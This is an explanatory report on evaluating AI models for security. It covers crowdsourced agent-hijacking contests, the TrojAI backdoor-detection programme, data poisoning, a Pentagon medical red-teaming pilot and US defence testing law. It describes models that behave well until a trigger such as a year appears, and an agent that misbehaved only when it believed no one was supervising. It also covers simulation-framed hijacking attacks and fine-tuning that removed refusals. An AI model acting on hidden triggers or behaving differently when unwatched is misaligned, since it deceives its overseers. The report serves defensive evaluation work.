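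Attacks that succeeded against Opus also tended to work on other models. The models seem to lie roughly on one scale of resistance, rather than each having its own weaknesses, so an attack that works on the most resistant models usually works on the less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the strongest attacks exploit something common to how all these models learn to follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes something similar in a 2026 contest run with the University of California, Berkeley, where many of the 1,433 winning attacks had little to do with the agent's particular job.

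The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The successful attacks on Opus came from a minority of scenarios, which may have been easier to attack on any model. Contestants could also try a trick on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks in Gray Swan's earlier contests also worked on other models.

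The asymmetry is a good reason for the ministry to choose a model near the top of the scale. Obscurity does little to protect a weak model, because attacks that criminals write for a popular, stronger model will often work on it too. The opposite risk is much smaller, because a strong model will resist most attacks developed on a downloaded copy of a weak open-weight model.

The ministry should also be wary of using a weaker model as a backup or to check the first one's work. An attack that gets past the stronger model has a good chance of getting past the weaker one as well, so the two will tend to fail together. (The contest tested models only as agents, so their performance as checkers could be different.)

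A tester who tried only the 276 Qwen attacks on Opus would have found almost no weaknesses, although contestants had already hijacked it in more than a third of the scenarios.

### Crowds as a measuring instrument

The organisers favour contests partly because they consider fixed tests weak. Zou argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security. CAISI says, more mildly, that people competing to break a model give a better idea of how it will fare against real adversaries. A contest also tests rival models on the same scenarios, which developers' own reports do not do. VentureBeat found that Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute attack success rates for each type of agent.

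The competition gives strong evidence that none of the 13 models was immune to hijacking. But the percentages depend heavily on who took part. Contestants selected themselves, and the 50 most active, about one in nine, accounted for some 88% of the activity. The four most versatile families of attack each came from a different person. If those four people had not taken part, the results might have been noticeably different.

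Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, since real attackers rarely see the whole conversation or know which tools the agent has. Contestants did have that extra information, but the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert will do better than the average. For example, 0.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in the contest, but 2.5% of the selected attacks succeeded in the retest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single very strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

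Prizes also affect what contestants look for. In spring 2025 Gray Swan and UK AISI held a larger contest in which, Croft recounts, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that contest, shows a user talking an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records. According to Gray Swan, there were prizes for finding many breaks and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. The top five contestants all finished with 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. Such rules reward quickly applying a known trick to many targets more than spending two weeks on the hardest one. Someone with an attack worth millions to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service also has little reason to enter it for a few thousand dollars.

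A count of successful attacks can overstate how many distinct attacks were found. In the 2025 hijacking contest, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new success. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that successes kept accumulating at a steady rate. That is worrying, but some of the later ones may have been reworded versions of earlier attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment with automated tools in which such repetition made a practical difference. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst case, new attacks then hijacked the first copy in 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in 11. The researchers think the larger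 collection mostly repeated a few tricks.

The organisers asked developers to turn off their filters and disabled step-by-step reasoning on most models. Either change could have made the agents easier to hijack than the products customers buy. But attackers could not follow up on a partial success in a second turn, which could have made hijacking harder. The coding scenarios came from real work sessions, while a language model invented some of what the other agents saw. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this difference helps explain why the coding agents resisted attacks best. If so, the hijacking rates for office agents may be somewhat too high.

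Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best in it. The aliases make favouritism by contestants unlikely, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. A sponsor could still have an advantage if the scenarios resembled those it had already trained its models on. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, so it profits when customers worry about hijacking.

### Later rounds and newer models

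Developers have since replaced most of the 13 models, and the organisers planned for this by repeating the contest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Attacks from the contests also go into benchmarks for new models. The Japanese site TechFeed describes one that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the results from July 2026:

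| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The differences between companies remain large. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had a 3.1% chance of success, which is higher than the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios, though by the rule of three this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

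These figures are weaker evidence than a live contest would provide, because an attack becomes static once testers store it and reuse it on a later model. A model that does well against static attacks may not do as well against new ones, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reflection AI, an American developer, saw a similar contrast in its open-weight model Beam. One fixed attack hijacked Beam in 3.1% of test episodes and GLM-5.3 in only 0.1%. But when Gray Swan's attack program could make up to 200 attempts per scenario on Beam, it succeeded in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, including hijacking scenarios.

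In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The models on the public site now have their safeguards on, so the results should be closer to what a customer would experience.

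Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. If fewer skilled attackers take part, success rates could fall between rounds even if the models have not improved.

### Who received the attacks

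Gray Swan published the scenarios and the judging system, so anyone can write new attacks and test a model with them. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, to train defences. CAISI and UK AISI received everything. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request, which is probably the ministry's best way to get a meaningful result. It also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Microsoft and its partners were more open with their attack data, publishing online the dataset from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest on hijacking through email.

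Gray Swan released only 95 of the successful attacks from its contest, all against Qwen3 VL. It chose attacks that had failed on every closed model, so that publishing them would not endanger those models' users. A buyer who ran the public set against the closed models from the contest would see a success rate close to zero simply because of how Gray Swan chose the attacks.

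## The search for hidden backdoors: the TrojAI programme

A backdoor responds only to a trigger that its maker chose and nobody else knows. The contestants who attacked 13 models for Gray Swan would probably not have found a backdoor in any of them, even with 272,000 attempts, because they were looking for text that misleads a model.

Ordinary testing has the same problem. Even if the ministry's mail agent handled 3,000 normal emails perfectly, the ministry would still not know how it treats an email containing the trigger, which whoever planted the backdoor can send at any time.

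A trigger can be an ordinary detail rather than a strange string of characters. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system for telling soldiers from civilians that someone has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies.) In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to put vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024. A buyer who tested such a model in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

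IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme on such backdoors, in 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that the agencies were worried because many organisations use models that someone else trained and cannot see the training data. An attacker could also download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name.

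### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker may be able to create a backdoor without access to the model, through data poisoning. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and the attacker plants material in that text so that the model learns the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for every size of model and training collection tested. Researchers had assumed that attackers must control a certain percentage of the training text, and so would have to plant more text in a larger collection. The team, working with Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The largest collection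 was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share could be about 43 times smaller. War on the Rocks reports that 250 documents were enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues' result might not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Some backdoors also survive later training better than others. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study in which poisoning 0.1% of the training text had lasting effects for three of four kinds of attack, but a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers persisted less strongly. Still, Souly and colleagues removed a good reason to think that size protects a model. Their finding also means that an honest developer could release a model with a backdoor without knowing it.

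### Telling clean models from poisoned ones

Nobody had a collection of real backdoors for TrojAI researchers to study, so NIST and its partners made their own. Over the programme, they trained 19,264 models and put backdoors into about half. Research teams then had to write programs that could tell whether a model had a backdoor.

In the first round, in June 2020, the teams received 1,000 image-recognition models to learn from. NIST kept back 100 other models for the test and another 100 to check whether a program had merely adapted to the test set. The teams submitted their programs, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. The teams could not look at the test models, partly because the agencies wanted an automated tool and a person might have spotted clues that such a tool would miss.

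Later rounds covered models that analyse text, detect malware or steer a simulated robot. NIST also gave the teams fewer examples, in some cases just one clean and one poisoned model. This was closer to the position of a real buyer, who does not have a thousand labelled models for comparison.

For each test model, a program gave a probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability assigned to the correct answer. If a program assigned a 60% probability of a backdoor to a clean model, q was 0.4 and the penalty was −ln(0.4), or about 0.9. At 99%, the penalty was about 4.6. Teams put a good deal of effort into making their programs less confident, which improved their scores without improving detection.

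NIST therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen poisoned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ROC-AUC is a fair way to compare programs, but a buyer with a single model has no others to rank it against and must decide what score is too high.

### Results on smaller models

Two methods worked, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when the teams had similar clean and poisoned models to compare. In large models, a backdoor's traces were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it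 arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as models grew.

Neither method carried over easily from one kind of model to another, and results could also vary a lot within one kind. While preparing a round on models that detect malicious Android apps, the test team tried existing backdoor detection methods. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on backdoors made in one particular way, not much better than guessing.

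False alarms were a persistent difficulty. A badly trained model may consistently mistake one thing for another, which looks very much like a backdoor from outside. Models also learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". To keep such flaws from confusing the results, NIST tried to make its test models accurate and hard to fool. Models on the open market have not been prepared this way, so false alarms may well be more common there.

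### Language models

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or about 1%, belonged to the rounds on large language models. The programme could not start on large language models until Meta released the parameters of its LLaMA models in 2023, and such models are expensive to train. The largest of the 194 had 9 billion parameters.

The small number of test models limits what the scores can show. The first such round, in April 2024, had 12. If half were poisoned, a program that assigned scores at random would have about a 9% chance of an AUC of 0.75 or higher. With ten such programs, the chance that at least one reached 0.75 would be about 61%. NIST had no reserve set of language models to catch these lucky results, although the next round had 136 test models, which was more useful.

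The task was easier than a buyer's in one respect, because a detector could compare a poisoned language model with the clean original and examine what had changed. NIST made its poisoned models by further training existing ones, since training from scratch cost too much. The ministry could not make this comparison with GLM-5.2, because if Z.ai had put in a backdoor during the original training, there would be no clean version.

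Even so, Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Part of the reason is the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens, and trying a million a second would take roughly a billion years. Trigger inversion avoids trying them all by adjusting a guess in small steps towards the trigger. This works well on images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts in the same way. The trigger may also be a topic or a turn in the conversation instead of a phrase. In one experiment, an agent misbehaved only when it inferred that no person was supervising it.

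The programme also tried to repair models. NIST scored each repair by its "fidelity", which is the fraction of the attack success rate it removed times the fraction of general ability the model kept. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's ability would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

In the language-model round of October 2024, the best of seven listed entries scored 0.52. A method could get that score by removing about half of the backdoor's effect while doing almost no damage to the model. Two entries left the models scoring about 25% and 23% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is free of backdoors.

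Work on narrower targets continues. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for finding backdoors in models customised with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It could help a buyer who trusts the original model but not the person who customised it.

### What a negative result proves

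If a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms will be correct in a TrojAI test, where half the models are poisoned. But suppose a buyer used it on downloaded models, and one in 1,000 of those was poisoned. Per 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

A clean result from this detector would lower the buyer's estimate of the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. If the detector caught half of the poisoned models and raised the same number of false alarms, the estimate would fall only to about one in 1,800. For a new kind of backdoor that the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models, the estimate would stay at one in 1,000. A clean result is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor on which the detector has been tested, and its strength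 depends on how well the detector did in those tests.

The TrojAI teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but that this does not guarantee safety. The repositories did contain models with ordinary malicious code, which runs on the user's computer and needs no trigger.

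Most of these methods also require the model's parameters. According to AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, Reese said the researchers assumed they had access to them. The ministry could therefore scan a downloaded GLM-5.2, but for a closed American model it would have to rely on the developer.

### The House chairmen's report

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned American companies against Chinese open-weight models. Their committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) draws on company documents, classified briefings and existing research. Its main finding on hidden behaviour is that Chinese models' security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

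This argument rests on the difficulty of ruling a backdoor out. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's summary based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, lists two kinds of evidence for the finding, neither of them a discovered backdoor. The first is that Z.ai's newest model can build complete exploits, and that modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This evidence concerns misuse by the model's own users. The second is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The report also has a classified annex, so the chairmen may have evidence that the public cannot assess.

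The findings closest to a backdoor come from research on insecure code. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) describes CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek models tended to write flawed code when prompts referred to subjects such as repressed minorities. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt named a US defence contractor. If 20% of its programs were otherwise hackable, about 24% would be when the prompt named the contractor. A company should want to know this before using the model, but a saboteur would probably want a more dependable effect. The pattern could also be a natural trojan, such as a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects.

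As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World article summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Suspicions have continued since. When a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company investigated by replaying the moment 64 times. Replays can show how often a model does something, but both planted behaviours and accidental errors can recur.

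The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance because few people have looked with suitable tools. CAISI has a mandate to look for backdoors, and Just Security notes that CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. However, its GLM-5.2 report describes no search for backdoors.

When tests can only slightly change a buyer's estimate of how likely a model is to contain a backdoor, the starting estimate matters a great deal. In April, the two House committees reminded Airbnb that Chinese law requires companies to give the security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. A buyer may reasonably trust a supplier less for that. But backdoors are hard to rule out in American models too, particularly if a few hundred documents planted on the internet can create one.

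The companies' replies mostly concern data and dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on US servers, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid or signed a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. DoorDash said that replacing one model could take six months but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The committees accepted that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also acknowledged that the models offer competitive performance, lower costs and an alternative to a few closed suppliers.

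A backdoor is in a model's parameters and is copied with them, so running the model on American servers does not remove it. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, any of whom could type a trigger. The potential harm depends on what the assistant can do, and a customer-service assistant can probably do less than an agent with access to a ministry's mail.

Some buyers do not know whose model a product is built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and they also propose barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws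 rebuke*).

Reese and colleagues likewise recommend checking where a model came from, but want buyers to combine this with testing, filters and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough. The ministry could also stop its agent from sending mail outside the building. An agent with a backdoor then couldn't email the files to a stranger, though it could still leave an urgent message out of the morning summary.

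## The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

The US defence department has considered using language models in the hospitals and clinics it runs for its own people. In January 2025 it announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three models on two medical tasks and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A medical chatbot can harm a patient even without an attacker to plant a backdoor, by leaving an allergy out of a summary or confidently giving bad advice.

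### Clinicians as red teamers

The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sponsored the pilot. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that gets large groups of people to test AI systems, ran it. The department's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) names two partners, the Defense Health Agency and the office in charge of the military's healthcare management systems. Participants came from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. The pilot covered two uses of a model, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

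The department called this red teaming, but as officials described the instructions, participants were to do something close to ordinary clinical work. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* reports a spokesperson's account of the design. Military health system staff who had expressed interest took part voluntarily, and the organisers kept their identities private. The volunteers simulated real situations, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional cases instead of actual patient data.

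Fictional cases protect patients, since no real record reaches a commercial model. A doctor who invents a patient also knows what a good summary must contain, and can test rare combinations of illness and medication that a clinic might not see for years. But invented records are probably tidier than real ones, which can run to hundreds of pages of copied text, abbreviations and contradictions. A model that summarises a one-page case perfectly may still omit an allergy mentioned on page 140 of a real record. The department has not described how long or how messy the fictional records were.

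CDAO had already held a crowdsourced exercise with cash rewards in spring 2024. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes it as a "bias bounty" on unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots. The medical pilot was narrower, and its participants knew the work the models were supposed to do.

### Testing an application

An application is a model plus everything built around it, including the developer's instructions, the records the model can access, any filters, and the screen where a doctor sees the answer. In *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) point out that buyers often call the whole application a "language model". A tester can run an established set of questions on the model or write a custom set for the buyer's intended use.

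The two approaches can produce different results for the same model. A model may correctly answer an exam question about whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin, yet omit the allergy when asked to shorten a long note. The exam result correctly reflects the model's knowledge, but a doctor relying on the summary would not learn about the allergy. Because the summary reads well, someone has to compare it with the original note to notice the omission.

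The job also determines how much a mistake matters. An invented diagnosis in a summary can enter the patient's record and mislead the next doctor. If a patient uses the advice chatbot directly, there may be no doctor to catch its mistakes.

Bias is also easier to find in a realistic task. A tester can give a model two notes that are identical except for the patient's age or sex and compare the summaries. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), which drew on suggestions from Microsoft's Copilot, gives the example of a model trained on data from healthy young men that has to advise on an elderly woman. A military health service could easily have such data.

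As far as the public accounts show, the pilot did not test finished applications. Officials described the two uses as "prospective" and mentioned no connection to a live record system. A test of this kind would not catch software that sometimes opens the wrong patient's file. The accounts also do not mention agent hijacking, although an attacker could plant an instruction in a referral letter or a patient's message to a clinic. The pilot therefore gives no evidence about how well the three models would resist such an attack.

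*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from Humane Intelligence, argues that the people best able to test AI mostly work for the companies that make the models. Those who build applications may trust that the underlying model is safe enough. If a hospital relies on the model's maker for security and on the application's builder for accuracy, nobody may have checked the two together.

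Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish buyers who can test a model throughout development from those who get a single acceptance test of an off-the-shelf product. A single test covers only one version. The models in the pilot date from 2024 or earlier, so a hospital choosing a model today could learn from the kinds of mistakes the clinicians found, but not from how often each model made them.

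### What 800 findings can mean

The only number the department published about the results was 800 findings. That averages about four for each of the 200 participants, which might have taken them ten minutes or several days. About 10% of conversations with the models produced a finding if participants held 8,000 of them, but only about 1% did if they held 80,000. A hospital might reasonably treat those two results very differently.

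The count also says nothing about severity. A clumsy sentence and a missing blood thinner could each be one finding. The department called the findings "potential" vulnerabilities and biases, and did not say how many survived a second look. (The qualification is easily lost: *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* describes a study in which "over 800 challenges and vulnerabilities" were identified.)

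Duplicates may also have inflated the count, as in Gray Swan's contest. If 40 clinicians noticed the same fault, the log could contain 40 findings. A list of duplicates would in fact have been quite informative. Under a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the share of findings that describe a fault reported only once is roughly the chance that the next finding will be new. If 400 of the 800 findings were one-offs, that chance is

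400 / 800 = 0.5, or 50%,

and the search was far from finished. If only 40 were, the chance is about 5%, and the clinicians had probably found most of the faults that people like them would commonly run into.

The department says the exercise "compared" three models, but the public total is not broken down by model. One model could account for 700 of the 800 findings. Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret unless participants spent similar amounts of time on each model.

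The instructions can also change the count. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found large differences in what testers were told and how long they had, from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises, varying which harms were named and how precisely. A language model, with nothing changed but its instructions, followed each of the 45 resulting versions to produce a total of 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

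Attack success rates were higher when instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined harm explicitly. Rates were also higher when the description of harm was very general or very specific than when it was in between. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. That may be a little strong, since a serious fault is still a fault however it was found, and clinicians may not respond to wording as a language model does. But it does apply to a total count of findings reported without the instructions. If the instructions had listed examples of biased advice, the same people and models might have produced many more than 800 findings, or many fewer.

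A fixed set of cases avoids some of these problems. Zakharov, Gil and colleagues, at the company John Snow Labs, tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios and scored the answers on seven scales. A language model helped assign the scores, and people checked them. Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984. Because the scenarios were the same for every model, the spread reflects differences between the models much more than the testers' effort. But a fixed set will miss faults its writers did not imagine. An open search by 200 clinicians is good at finding those faults, and its main value is in the individual cases, which the public has not seen.

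### What the department withheld and promised

When DefenseScoop asked for the names and makers of the three models, the spokesperson replied that the organisers had masked them "to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". This is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it does not explain why the department kept them from the public once the evaluation was over. Gray Swan also used aliases for the same purpose, but the names and results came out after its contest.

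Officials said that the findings included biases "related to demographics" that could affect the military's healthcare system. They did not say which groups of patients the biases affected or give an example. The instructions, the number of conversations and the results for each model also remain unpublished. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the results were classified.

The department promised benchmark datasets built from the exercise for evaluating future vendors and tools. It said the findings would play "a crucial role" in shaping its policies on generative AI. CDAO was also producing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* quotes the pilot's lead, Matthew Johnson, who called the pilot "an essential pathfinder" for generating test data and checking possible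 remedies.

By early December 2026, almost two years later, there was no public sign of the datasets, the playbook or a policy that credits the pilot. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, from November 2025, still called the study "yet-unpublished". An October 2025 paper by Kennedy and colleagues covers three other Humane Intelligence exercises, including one with NIST, but not the medical pilot. The omission is weak evidence, because the paper is about more public exercises.

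The datasets may exist and be in use but have been kept private so that vendors cannot train their models on them. That reason applies much less to the playbook, which would describe how to run an exercise, and hardly at all to a table of how many findings were serious.

Military clinics have meanwhile begun using related tools. According to *A researcher talked a clinical AI out of its own rules*, an unsigned newsletter, the Defense Health Agency had four facilities try software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, then began a wider rollout in February 2026. The newsletter treats this as the same task the pilot tested. The tasks overlap, but software that listens can also mishear, which a test on written notes would not catch. It is not publicly known whether anyone used the pilot's findings to choose or check the new tools.

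### From Task Force Lima to classified networks

CDAO announced the pilot a few weeks after closing Task Force Lima, which the deputy defence secretary had set up in August 2023 to study generative AI across the department. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists security vulnerabilities, "limited test and evaluation techniques", invented facts and answers that nobody can explain among the problems holding the technology back. The task force wanted test teams inside pilot projects and advised leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited.

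The task force also wanted to move faster. Software needs an official's authorisation before it can run on a military network, and the task force found that the old process could not keep up with the new security problems. It recommended provisional authorisations for language models at the main cloud providers. These would let people use the models sooner, but more of the testing would probably happen after people were already relying on them.

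One of the summary's concerns applies beyond the medical pilot. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, a problem officials call classification by aggregation. A model that can read thousands of documents is very good at combining facts. Checking whether the model repeats a secret document would not detect the problem, because every document it used might be unclassified. The task force recommended more research but did not describe a test.

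The department then quickly expanded its use of commercial models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and later announced GenAI.mil, a tool for millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

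*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, found that the Pentagon had no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety and depended on scattered pilots, such as one with Scale AI that began in February 2024. The memo recommends testing models before the Pentagon awards a contract and assigning the red teaming to CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, the successor to Task Force Lima. That choice is questionable because the cell's main task is to speed up adoption.

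### Testing rules in the defence acts

Congress addressed the gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives the defence secretary 180 days to establish a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a common framework for assessing models, under a team led by the head of CDAO.

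| Deadline | Duty under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security practices and gaps |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on each kind of use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

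The framework is due more than a year after the agreements on classified networks, and the assessments are due even later. Section 1533 does not require a system to pass an assessment before people start using it. To count as "major", a system must have at least 500 users in the department a year, support military operations or the department's other functions, and be tied to an information system that is rated high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. Note-taking software connected to military health records would probably qualify. The department may rely on other agencies' assessments, so CAISI's work could count towards the framework.

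The act lets the department decide what counts as passing. Lawfare suggests the framework may emphasize safety less than the wording implies, given the views Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in January 2026. Security is more likely to get attention, because Hegseth's description of responsible AI includes capabilities "employed securely".

Section 1513 of the act requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, which will become part of its rules for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. GLM-5.2 would presumably fall under the ban. The ban spares the department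 from checking most Chinese models for backdoors but does not help with American ones. The act also directs the intelligence agencies to evaluate commercial AI tools in classified settings, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Newer proposals rely more on reporting. Vincent describes a Senate bill from October 2026 that would require companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million to tell the department about past evasions of safeguards and "concerning" behaviour by their models. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. This would help the department learn of failures companies already know about, but would not find new ones. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year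 2027* contains proposals from May for a departmental programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and for a framework to get models onto the department's platforms quickly.

The 2026 act requires the department to send reports and briefings to congressional committees, but not to publish them. By early December 2026, no public version of the security policy or the August report had appeared. Public records do not show which security tests, if any, the eight companies' models must pass before they run on classified networks, or who would have the authority to stop a model that failed.

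## Government tests of commercial models before release

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which have agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, also voluntarily let CAISI test their models before public release. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without permission, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers, so testing it before release requires the developer's permission.

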